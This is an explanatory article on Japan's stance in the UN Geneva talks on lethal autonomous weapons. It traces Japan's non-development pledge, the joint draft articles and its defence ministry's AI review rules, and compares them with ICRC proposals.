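# Japan's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN talks on conventional weapons

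## What are the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and how has Japan taken part?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Since 2017 most of the work has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"). Japan has taken part since the talks began. It says it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, and it prioritizes effective rules agreed by consensus over an early binding treaty.

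### Which weapons the talks are about

No treaty defines LAWS. Japan uses a description from the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a proposal it submitted with the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and Canada. The description covers weapons that, after somebody switches them on, can find and choose their own targets and use lethal force against them with no further action by an operator. A person may still choose the area and time and launch the weapon, but does not pick the particular target. The six states specified that the description applies only to their proposal.

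It is hard to say whether some existing weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, pointed in 2016 to Israel's Harpy drone, which automatically finds and destroys radar emitters, and to the American Phalanx system, which does much the same to missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. Whether these count depends a lot on what "lethal" means. In *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), Japan suggested concentrating on weapons designed to kill people directly, on the grounds that broader rules would tempt states to evade them for the sake of their own security. As for autonomy, the expert group agreed in 2018 that it is a spectrum and that a purely technical threshold would be difficult to set.

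The group finally agreed on a characterisation of LAWS in September 2026, but its outer limits are still open. Italy's delegate called it broad enough to allow further refinement in later negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software.

### A convention made of protocols

The CCW is mostly a framework. Its bans and restrictions are in attached protocols, each on one kind of weapon. One covers mines and booby traps, for example, and another bans lasers built to blind people. To add a protocol, the parties agree on a mandate to negotiate, work out a text, and then adopt it.

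An adopted protocol binds only the states that separately consent to it, and a state can belong to the CCW while staying outside a protocol it dislikes. Japan has used this rule to encourage more countries to join the CCW. In November 2017 the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament (2017) proposed advising countries outside the CCW to ratify "only acceptable Protocols in the beginning", because taking on all of them at once may be too hard. A military power could likewise decline to join a protocol on LAWS, and would then take on no new duty.

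### How one objection stops a decision

The parties decide by consensus, which means that they adopt a text only if no participating state objects. A state that dislikes a decision can let it pass by staying silent, but one state's objection is enough to prevent negotiations on a protocol, even if the other 127 parties want them.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, whereas a single objection can block a decision in the Geneva talks. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted a resolution asking the Secretary-General for a report on LAWS, with 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), an overview of the international debate by the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, lists Russia and India among the four opponents. At the CCW review conference of November 2026, Russia blocked formal negotiations and the parties settled for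 more talks until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The need for consensus also shapes the texts that pass. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that any deal under this rule was likely to rest on a low common denominator. Two months earlier, Austria and Panama had described a similar problem with the expert group's report, though both let it pass. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted "very important gaps", which it attributed to the need for consensus.

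### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Russia, which opposes new restrictions on LAWS, and Austria, which wants a protocol, agree that IHL already applies to these weapons but disagree on whether it needs additional rules.

International humanitarian law (IHL) bans outright any weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a specific target. The legality of every other weapon depends on how people use it, and the delegates in Geneva keep returning to the same few rules.

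- Distinction: attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. A drone crew may strike a tank on a road but not the school bus behind it.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Bringing down an occupied apartment block to destroy one army truck parked beside it would break this rule.
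- Precautions in attack: attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians. A commander who can destroy a railway bridge just as well at night, when no passenger trains run, should not do it at noon.

Autonomy makes all of this harder because the commander has to judge in advance, for a whole area and period, and the weapon selects its target later. A school bus may arrive in between. With an ordinary weapon, somebody usually looks at the target, or at information about it, before deciding to attack. The expert group agreed in 2019 that international humanitarian law places its obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, not machines. A person must therefore make the legal judgement at some point, and much of the argument in Geneva is about when they must make it and how well informed they must be.

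States are also supposed to identify unlawful weapons before any soldier uses them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. There is no outside inspector. Japan (2024) noted in a paper for the UN that each country chooses how to carry out the review, and suggested that states share guidelines and good practices. Five years earlier, it had proposed a firmer measure that would require states to report on how they observe Article 36 through the CCW's annual reports.

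Legal review is harder to apply to an autonomous system than to a rifle, because the system may change after it passes review, through a software update or its own learning. In September 2026 the United States and France each listed the review of modified systems among the matters the expert group had not managed to settle.

### From informal meetings to the 2026 report

The parties decided in November 2013 to discuss LAWS, and held informal meetings of experts in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. The third meeting recommended a more formal body (Acheson, 2016, *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*), and the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the expert group in December 2016. (The parties hold these larger conferences about every five years.) A session planned for August 2017 did not take place, which the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament called regrettable,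 and the group first met on 13–17 November 2017. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the main conclusions were that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict.

In 2019 the group affirmed 11 Guiding Principles, and the parties endorsed them that November. Some restate existing law, including the application of IHL and the duty to review new weapons. Under the principle that delegates cite most in later papers, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under others, states should guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups, assess risks from the design stage on, and avoid anthropomorphising the technology or hampering its peaceful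 uses. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. States affirmed all 11 "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no government gave up a position by agreeing. Japan's ambassador, Nobushige Takamizawa, welcomed them as "an accomplishment and concrete step forward" and went on to mention what remained to be done (Takamizawa 2019, *Statement by Mr. Nobushige Takamizawa*).

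The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any advance towards legally binding measures at the next review conference, in December 2021, and that the conference failed to reflect eight years of work. Japan has therefore used the consensus rule to object, as well as advocating it.

The parties changed their approach at their meeting of 15–17 November 2023. They asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures, and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration with no legal force, so governments that want a treaty and those that don't could work on the same draft.

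Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired this phase, which had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. During the second session of 2024 he put forward a "rolling text", a draft of the elements that he kept revising as states commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three updates to the characterisation of LAWS alone between 27 and 30 August 2024. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Besides the characterisation, the agreed elements cover the application of IHL, human judgement and control, ways of reducing risk, and accountability. The group recommended that the review conference endorse them and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

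### Who speaks for Japan, and what it has contributed

Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body that also sits in Geneva, normally speaks for Japan in these meetings. Toshio Sano held the post when the talks began, and the record then lists Nobushige Takamizawa, Ichiro Ogasawara and, in 2026, Tomiko Ichikawa. *Statements Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, from the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, shows that the deputy, Shigeru Umetsu, gave the general statements at both expert group sessions of 2024. Officials from the foreign and defence ministries also attend. Heigo Sato, an arms control scholar at Takushoku University, attended several meetings and spoke on the military effects panel at the group's first session.

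Japan's main contributions, in order:

- May 2014: Sano told the first informal meeting that Japan would not develop fully autonomous weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Clash of Killer Robots?*
- April 2016: Japan stated at the third informal meeting that it had no plan to develop robots "with humans out of the loop".
- November 2017: Japan spoke on three days of the expert group's first session, by the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and asked the parties' annual meeting that month for balanced discussion and continuity.
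- April and August 2018: Japan took the floor on eight days across the two sessions that appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*; in August it called for meaningful human control over weapons.
- March 2019: Japan submitted a working paper on definition, lethality and human control, and Takamizawa repeated at the session's opening that Japan had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, as the Associated Press (2019) reported.
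- 2022: Japan began to submit joint working papers with like-minded states.
- March 2023: Japan and five other states submitted the joint draft articles on prohibitions and regulatory measures; Poland joined them in May.
- May 2024: Japan sent the UN a working paper on its own account, covering everything from definition to legal review.
- 2024: ten states, now including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, submitted the joint draft articles again.
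- 2025: the same states submitted them once more, with Czechia as an eleventh sponsor (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* has the full list).
- November 2025: in Japan's *Working paper* (2025), addressed to the parties' annual meeting, the government promised to spare no effort in forming effective rules.
- September 2026: Ichikawa (2026), in *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, praised the expert group's report and asked for the talks to continue within the CCW.

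These entries differ considerably in importance. The November 2025 paper is two pages long and is dated ten days after the scheduled end of the meeting it was for. Reaching Critical Will reported that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, which is probably why Japan put its remarks in writing. Three days after the expert group had finished, Ichikawa addressed the committee preparing the review conference, so the statement did not shape the group's text.

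Japan explains its own reasoning at length in its 2019 and 2024 papers. But even the 2024 paper repeatedly refers readers to the joint draft articles for the actual measures on preventing unlawful weapons, regulating the others and ensuring accountability. Japan wrote those articles, which detail what it would have armed forces do, with the United States and other partners.

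## What has Japan said it will not develop, and what does that leave open?

Japan has repeatedly told the Geneva talks that it does not plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its wording has changed. In April 2016 its delegation said it had "no plan to develop robots with humans out of the loop", which might kill indiscriminately. (People are out of the loop when they neither approve an attack nor supervise the machine closely enough to stop it.) In its 2019 paper, Japan said it had "no plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". By May 2024 it was saying that it does not intend to develop weapons with lethal force "that operate completely without human involvement".

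On a literal reading, the pledge has become narrower. Suppose a commander launches a drone that picks its own targets, and nobody can contact it afterwards. Humans are arguably out of the loop, since nobody can stop an attack, but the drone does not operate *completely* without human involvement, because a commander launched it. The government doesn't seem to think it has changed the pledge. In 2024 it presented the new wording as something it had "repeatedly stated".

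### What kind of promise this is

The pledge is a statement of intention, and a later government could abandon it without breaking any treaty. In the same 2024 paper, Japan was firmer about weapons whose use is already illegal, saying it "will not" research, develop or operate them.

Part of Japan's reasoning also depends on the state of technology. It believes that, "at least in the present moment", lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement are not necessarily able to ensure compliance with IHL. Better sensors and software could weaken that reason. Japan's other main reason is that, if no human is involved, it may be hard to identify a commander or operator responsible for the consequences. That reason would probably still apply even if the technology improved.

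The pledge covers only development, not purchases. Buying such a weapon abroad would still contradict Japan's position in Geneva that states should not use them.

### A broad class and a much smaller one

The pledge in Japan's 2024 paper covers only the development of autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. The paper also contains a broader description of autonomous weapons, from the joint draft articles, which covers weapons that select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.

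Suppose a warship is about to enter a dangerous strait, and its commander orders the crew to put a ship-defence gun in automatic mode. The gun then tracks and fires at whatever flies at the ship, without further human approval. Because nobody chooses the particular target, the gun meets the broad description, at least if it may fire on aircraft with people aboard. The pledge doesn't cover it, because the commander decided when and where to switch it on and can order the crew to switch it off.

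| Weapon | Selects and attacks without further intervention | Operates completely without human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot approves each target | No | No |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode under a commander's orders | Yes | No |
| Armed drone that starts its own missions, with no commander | Yes | Yes |

The expert group's September 2026 characterisation of LAWS is much closer to the broad class. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), it covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and may cause death. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing, but the gun's commander decides neither. Japan could therefore keep to the wording of its pledge and still develop weapons that fit the agreed characterisation.

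Press reports often miss this. Jiji Press's headline *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) was much broader than the paper it reported on, although the article quoted the narrower wording further down.

### The autonomous weapons Japan does want

In 2019 Japan wrote that it intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons with meaningful human control. It gave several reasons, which it mostly repeated in 2024:

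- Such weapons need fewer personnel, and they do not tire over long hours.
- They can take over miscellaneous duties in which people make mistakes.
- More accurate strikes can reduce harm to civilians, and human involvement combined with some autonomy can improve compliance with IHL.

Neither paper contains figures for any of these benefits. The most plausible is the need for fewer personnel, since Japan's population is shrinking. When Defence Minister Nakatani announced rules for military AI, he cited both the "rapidly declining population" and new ways of warfare (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025).

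But saving personnel can conflict with keeping people involved. A navy saves far more personnel if one sailor supervises twenty uncrewed boats instead of one, but that sailor then has much less time to judge each attack. In 2019, Japan acknowledged a different drawback, which is that governments may be more willing to start or escalate a war when they risk fewer of their own soldiers.

*The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists projects including an uncrewed combat-support vessel (fiscal 2024 to 2030), ground vehicles and AI for drones. *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (陈, 2026), a hostile article from Chinese state media, cites Japanese reports of a draft plan to buy about 52,000 uncrewed systems in fiscal 2027–2031. That number is weak evidence of autonomy, since people can steer uncrewed vehicles remotely.

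In 2019 Japan also argued that highly automated weapons already in operation should not face restrictions, "because these systems are designed to ensure meaningful human control". This would presumably cover the ship-defence gun. Japan did not name the systems it meant or explain how much control their crews have, so other states could not check the claim.

### From "control" to "judgment"

In 2019 Japan called meaningful human control "indispensable" for lethal weapons. In 2024 it asked instead for an "appropriate level of human judgment", within a responsible chain of human command and control.

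Japan said in 2024 that it did not insist on one fixed term for human involvement because states use "control", "judgment" and "supervision" in different senses and disagree about how to describe the degree of involvement. It also said that what counts as "meaningful" may vary with the weapon, how it is operating and future technology. Japan therefore wanted states to agree first that weapons must remain "human-centric" and reflect human intentions, and then to share practical ways to achieve this.

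The new phrase leaves more room, because "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does, whereas a commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence afterwards. Changing "meaningful" to "appropriate" does not make the requirement any more precise.

Japan asked for more human control in 2024 than in 2019. In 2019, its example of meaningful human control was proper operation by a person with sufficient information about the weapon. In 2024, it still required sufficient information and added that commanders must be able to operate the weapon as they intend. It also called for the weapon's effects to be more predictable and reliable, as a prerequisite for human judgement. The 2019 and 2024 papers both treat the human role as a way to prevent or correct malfunctions. Neither sets a minimum standard for that role, such as the time an operator must have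 to cancel an attack.

So Japan seems to have adopted looser wording without clearly lowering its requirements for the weapons it intends to build. The looser wording matters more for the weapons it rules out. Suppose an operator must press "approve" every two seconds and sees no information about the targets. Few people would call that meaningful control, but the operator is involved, so the weapon doesn't operate completely without human involvement.

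### Why Japan keeps LAWS apart from other military AI

Japan wants states to discuss LAWS separately from military AI in general. Armed forces already use AI lawfully in existing weapons and for many other purposes, including helping officers make decisions. Japan argues that these uses are different in nature from LAWS, so talks about prohibiting and restricting weapons should not cover them. It also fears that targeting a technology rather than a type of weapon would discourage civilian research. For example, the same image-recognition method might guide a missile or find survivors after an earthquake.

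Japan therefore seeks rules on LAWS in the CCW, while for other military AI it supports the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits and the US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024. Japan expects the summits and the declaration to complement the CCW talks.

The separation affects targeting in practice. In a UN paper on military AI other than LAWS, Japan (2025) listed seven fields in which its defence ministry concentrates on using AI, the first of which is detecting and identifying targets. Ichikawa (2026) told diplomats in Geneva that June, in *Statement by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, that the ministry's policy is for AI to support human decisions and that human involvement is "essential".

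Japan's pledge therefore does not cover software that finds targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves nearly everything it suggests. There is a good case for treating such software separately, because a human can still refuse. But as officers have less time to check, that case weakens and the dangers become more like those of lethal autonomous weapons.

### How the defence ministry applies the pledge

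Japan's Ministry of Defense first put the pledge into its AI policy in July 2024. The policy said the government has "no intention to develop a fully autonomous system" without human judgement, as quoted in Asia News Network's *Japan’s Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets*. Eleven months later, the ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) turned the pledge into a three-stage test for new projects.

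1. Officials ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability. Software that predicts engine faults on an uncrewed boat would probably not, so the office running the project could mostly assess itself. Software that aims the boat's gun would go to the next stage.
2. Before the project starts, reviewers who include legal experts check it against two requirements. The weapon must be usable lawfully, and it must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. If the project fails, the ministry cancels it.
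3. Reviewers then check the technology at several milestones, the last of them before operation begins. They ask, for example, whether the design gives operators a clear role, discourages excessive reliance on the AI and includes a safety mechanism.

At the second stage, the reviewers also ask whether the design allows "an appropriate level of human judgment to intervene" within a responsible chain of command. This makes the test stricter than the pledge. A weapon that gives its operator two seconds to press "approve" is not completely without human involvement, but it should fail this test.

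The guideline therefore puts the pledge into practice, within limits. It applies only to research and development, so it would not cover a finished weapon bought abroad. It also defines AI as machine learning, so it would not cover an automatic gun that follows fixed, hand-written rules, however little its crew intervenes. The ministry decides case by case how to respond to projects that had already begun by June 2025, which probably include the combat-support vessel (from fiscal 2024) and the AI for drones (from fiscal 2022). The ministry may also revise the requirement that reflects the pledge if international discussions change Japan's thinking.

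Outsiders may find it hard to tell how strictly the reviewers apply the test. The Japan Times pointed out that ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and that the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI data related to their intellectual property.

In November 2026 the defence ministry added a broader policy, the "Defense AI Vision". It restates that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond the reach of human involvement, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026). The first of the policy's five principles is that humans make the judgements and bear the responsibility. People are to set an AI system's purpose and the limits of its authority, monitor it and be able to intervene.

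The ministry contrasts this with an arrangement in which people only check the AI's output. The change could strengthen human control, because people would set the limits in advance, but it could also mean that they check fewer individual decisions. The effect depends largely on which tasks people will supervise and at what stage, which the ministry has left to later implementation plans.

### Does the pledge exclude enough?

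It is hard to think of a weapon that the pledge clearly excludes, because somebody designs every weapon and somebody normally decides to deploy it. Japan itself wants human involvement considered throughout a weapon's life cycle. If involvement at any stage were enough, almost no weapon would operate completely without it, and Japan would have given up very little. The pledge excludes more if involvement means an appropriate level of judgement about the use of force, which is how the ministry's reviewers are supposed to approach it.

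Many critics of autonomous weapons want different limits from Japan's. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation with roots in Japan, called for a comprehensive ban on systems designed to select and engage human targets in *SGI Issues Statement Calling for Early Regulation of Autonomous Weapons*. It also warned that "semi-automated" attacks involving civilians would remove the restraint of human conscience. Neither organisation was addressing Japan's pledge specifically, but both would prohibit weapons that the pledge allows, such as a drone that hunts soldiers within an area chosen by its commander.

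Japan argues that the degree of autonomy is a poor basis for a ban because autonomy is a spectrum, the technology keeps changing, and international humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human involvement. It would rather judge a weapon by whether soldiers can use it lawfully, and it also wants restrictions on weapons outside the prohibited class. Japan considers a crime committed with a lawful weapon a separate issue from whether the weapon itself is legal.

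This is a reasonable reply to the fear that everything outside the pledge would go unregulated. It is a weaker answer to people who object to a machine choosing whom to kill, however accurately it chooses.

Politicians have debated LAWS in Japan's parliament, the Diet, since 2015, according to Akimoto's *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)*. On 1 December 2026 the Communist lawmaker Taku Yamazoe asked in an upper house committee who would be responsible for wrong commands or actions under the AI that the new policy envisages. A ministry official replied that the ministry would continue to study the matter, according to *自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ* (2026), a report in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The question was about AI in command systems, which Japan treats separately from LAWS, but Japan argues for human involvement in both so that the person responsible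 can be identified.

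## Which weapons would Japan prohibit, and how would it regulate the rest?

Japan accepts the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. On 7 March 2023 its ambassador, Ichiro Ogasawara, told the expert group that there was "no objection to the two-tier approach" (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, 2023). Japan separates the two tiers by whether armed forces can use a weapon in compliance with IHL, not by how autonomous the weapon is.

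Japan would regulate a torpedo that picks out enemy warships by itself in an empty stretch of ocean, because a navy could use it lawfully even though it is highly autonomous. Japan would prohibit a drone designed to attack hospitals, regardless of its autonomy. Ogasawara therefore objected to sorting weapons under names such as "fully autonomous" and "partially autonomous".

On this reading the prohibited tier is small, because most weapons have some lawful use. For example, a drone that attacks any moving vehicle and can't tell an ambulance from a tank would be illegal to use over a city, but might be legal over a desert containing only enemy armour. Lawyers could still argue that the drone is inherently indiscriminate. If they lost, it would fall into the regulated tier.

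Other states draw the line between prohibited and regulated weapons differently. At informal talks in June 2022, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Switzerland wanted ethics to help set that line and wanted to ban systems used without enough human control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022). Two governments can therefore both support the two-tier approach and still disagree about how to treat a large share of the weapons.

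### From good practices to draft articles

Japan worked out the details with partners, first in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a joint text with Australia, Canada, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Much of it repeats sentences that the expert group had already agreed, citing the original reports. The six states added rules on what developers must not design, and good practices such as realistic testing and operator training. Governments would apply all this "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily.

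In March 2023 the same six states submitted seven draft articles, which are more specific about what commanders must do. For example, the 2022 text covers proportionality in one sentence, whereas the 2023 text lists six kinds of information that a commander may need to weigh. The articles leave out two of the earlier good practices, independent ethics reviews and protection against hacking, although an annex mentions hacking. Four more states had joined as sponsors by 2024.

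### What the seven articles require

Article 1 deals with weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully. It prohibits designing an autonomous weapon to do any of the following:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible.

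"Invariably" is a demanding word. A weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would escape that particular prohibition.

But the article also sets a broader rule that states may develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. To that end, developers should test the weapon rigorously and have lawyers review it. They should also consider safety features, though no particular one is compulsory. These include limits on the weapon's targets, area and operating time, a self-destruct mechanism, and ways to reduce automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

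Under Article 2, a soldier who relies on the machine must do so in good faith and with due diligence, given the information available at the time. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the autonomous function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew with a missile twenty seconds away can therefore justify relying on automation more easily than officers planning a strike for next week.

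Article 3, on distinction, requires commanders and operators to intend to hit military objectives, or to keep the enemy out of a place that is itself a military objective, such as a mountain pass. The targets may be "specific or potential", so a commander doesn't need to know in advance which tank the weapon will hit. The weapon needs "adequate reliability" in the circumstances, but the sponsors gave no figure.

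Under Article 4, a commander must not order an attack after concluding that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The commander should consider the relevant information, which may include how many civilians and real targets are likely to be in the area and how well the weapon tells them apart. Read alone, the article does not stop a commander who never makes this assessment from ordering an attack, but such a commander would presumably fail the due diligence test in Article 2.

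Article 5 requires commanders and planners to assess which precautions are feasible. They might change the time or place of an attack, warn civilians, monitor the weapon or choose a smaller munition. The sponsors also thought that an autonomous weapon could itself be a precaution, for example if it were more accurate than the artillery that would otherwise be used. Monitoring is only one possible precaution, so the articles don't require anyone to be able to watch the weapon or call it back.

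Under Article 6, on accountability, states should deploy autonomous weapons only if they train their forces in IHL, have domestic law to hold personnel accountable, and keep a responsible chain of human command. They should also report and investigate incidents, and give operators understandable controls, guidance, training and rules of engagement.

Under Article 7, the articles create no legal obligations and do not let anyone depart from existing ones. Ignoring the measures would break the law only if existing law already required them.

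### A munition that hunts tanks for half an hour

A hypothetical munition flies over 10 square kilometres for up to 30 minutes and attacks the first tank it recognises. It carries one warhead, and nobody can recall it.

The first decisions come at the design stage, under Article 1. Developers choose what the munition will recognise as a tank, and they build in the boundary, the time limit and a mechanism that disarms it after half an hour. If tests show that it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank, lawyers need to know how that rate was measured, because tests on open desert roads are a poor guide to how the munition will perform in a snowy village with tractors.

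When planning an attack, a commander has to combine that error rate with conditions in the target area. Suppose enemy tanks are hiding there and 40 civilian vehicles will cross the area between 5:00 and 5:30 p.m. If the errors are independent and the munition doesn't attack a real tank first, the chance that it mistakes at least one civilian vehicle for a tank is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At 3:00 a.m., with four civilian vehicles in the area, the chance is about 4%.

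So the commander should wait until night if the tanks will still be there (Article 5). Whether a 4% risk is acceptable depends on how many people might die and how much the attack would achieve (Article 4). The commander also has to consider alternatives (Article 2). If a missile crew that can see the tank could destroy it just as well, relying on the munition is harder to justify. The draft articles set no maximum error rate, area or search time, so two conscientious commanders could reach different answers.

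If a convoy of refugees drives into the area ten minutes after launch, the commander can do nothing. A data link would have made monitoring the munition an obvious precaution, but the army was free to build it without one, as long as its effects remained controllable in the circumstances. If the munition hits a bus, Article 6 calls for a report, an investigation and, where appropriate, action against the people responsible. The investigators would judge the commander on what was known at launch. An honest and careful commander might well have done nothing wrong, in which case the state would be responsible for the attack if it was unlawful.

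### Weapons without human involvement

Japan went further in its own paper of May 2024 than in the joint text. Japan (2024) listed two classes of weapon that states must not allow to be developed or used. The first is weapons that cannot be used lawfully, as in Article 1. The second is lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, a phrase Japan also used in its pledge about its own weapons.

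Japan added that these weapons "do not involve an appropriate level of human judgment" and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. It is unclear whether this explains what "completely without human involvement" means or adds further conditions. If it adds conditions, having an operator who approves every attack without checking it would put a weapon outside the class.

This is somewhat inconsistent with Ogasawara's objection the year before, because "completely without human involvement" means much the same as "fully autonomous".

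They can be reconciled in two ways. First, the 2024 phrase describes what people do, while "fully autonomous" describes the machine, and a sophisticated weapon can still have a commander. Second, Japan derived the prohibition from IHL, partly because it is difficult to find anyone responsible, so a weapon for which nobody is responsible would arguably fall under Article 1 anyway.

Japan's IHL test and its separate prohibition don't conflict for now, since Japan doubts that weapons without human involvement can ensure compliance with IHL. But if such a weapon could one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than any human, and the law held the state's leaders responsible for it, the weapon might pass the IHL test and still be prohibited. Japan has not explained which rule should prevail in that case.

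### What critics would add

The main criticism of the joint text is that it largely restates existing law, which is nearly explicit in Article 7. Japan would answer that the difficult part is applying the law to new weapons, and Ogasawara called for states to clarify concretely how it applies. The munition example supports that answer to some extent, because a list of things to check is far more useful to a commander than "take precautions". But the example doesn't address the concerns of people who think existing law permits too much.

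Stop Killer Robots reported that in June 2022 several states also raised two more specific objections to the *Principles and Good Practices*. The first was that the text did not prohibit weapons that people cannot sufficiently control. The second was that it prohibited certain designs, although weapons are rarely designed to break the law and violations usually come from how they work in practice. The 2023 articles kept the word "designed" in all three prohibitions, but the broader rule on anticipating and controlling effects partly answers the second objection because it applies whatever the designers intended.

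The joint articles also contain no ban on targeting people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers one indispensable. In August 2026 ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticised the expert group's July draft, not the joint articles, for this omission, and proposed two additions:

- States would prohibit developing or using LAWS that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
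- States would restrict the use of LAWS to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the laws of war. The weapon would have to detect when a soldier is wounded or surrendering, because that soldier is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

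Its reason for the restriction on objects is that their status can change. A civilian bus may be a military objective while it carries troops in the morning but not when it carries passengers again in the afternoon, whereas a tank remains one all day. The joint articles use the ordinary legal definition, under which an object can also become a target through its location, purpose or use.

| Weapon | Joint draft articles | Japan's 2024 paper | ICRC's proposals |
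|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that attacks tanks in an area its commander chose | Regulated | Regulated | Regulated |
| The same munition, set to attack civilian pickup trucks that fighters are using | Regulated | Regulated | Prohibited |
| Drone that hunts enemy soldiers in an area its commander chose | Regulated | Regulated | Prohibited |
| Armed drone that starts its own missions, with no commander | Prohibited if no commander or operator would be responsible | Prohibited | Ruled out for lack of human control |

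The sponsors replied in 2022 that only their proposal could achieve consensus in the CCW. They were right that requiring consensus makes additions like the ICRC's very hard to get, but their own text didn't achieve consensus either. The expert group instead adopted a set of elements that its chair had drafted.

### How the September 2026 elements compare

The elements that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 are structured similarly to the joint articles. They too contain prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript. The day before the adoption, Switzerland had asked whether the draft kept the logic of the two-tier approach, and thought on a first reading that it did (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)).

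The similarity between the texts doesn't show that Japan shaped the outcome, because one would expect similar texts when everybody starts from the same agreed wording. The rule that nobody may use a weapon incapable of lawful use was in the group's 2019 report, years before the joint articles, and the parties repeated it in 2021. The chair also borrowed wording from the group's 2023 report and from the CCW's preamble.

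The elements are clearer about which weapons they cover. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record before the adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The characterisation excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have determined. An attack might fall outside it if officers send the munition against one particular column of tanks that they have identified, but falls inside if they send it to look for any tank within the 10 square kilometres, because the munition then determines which objects to attack.

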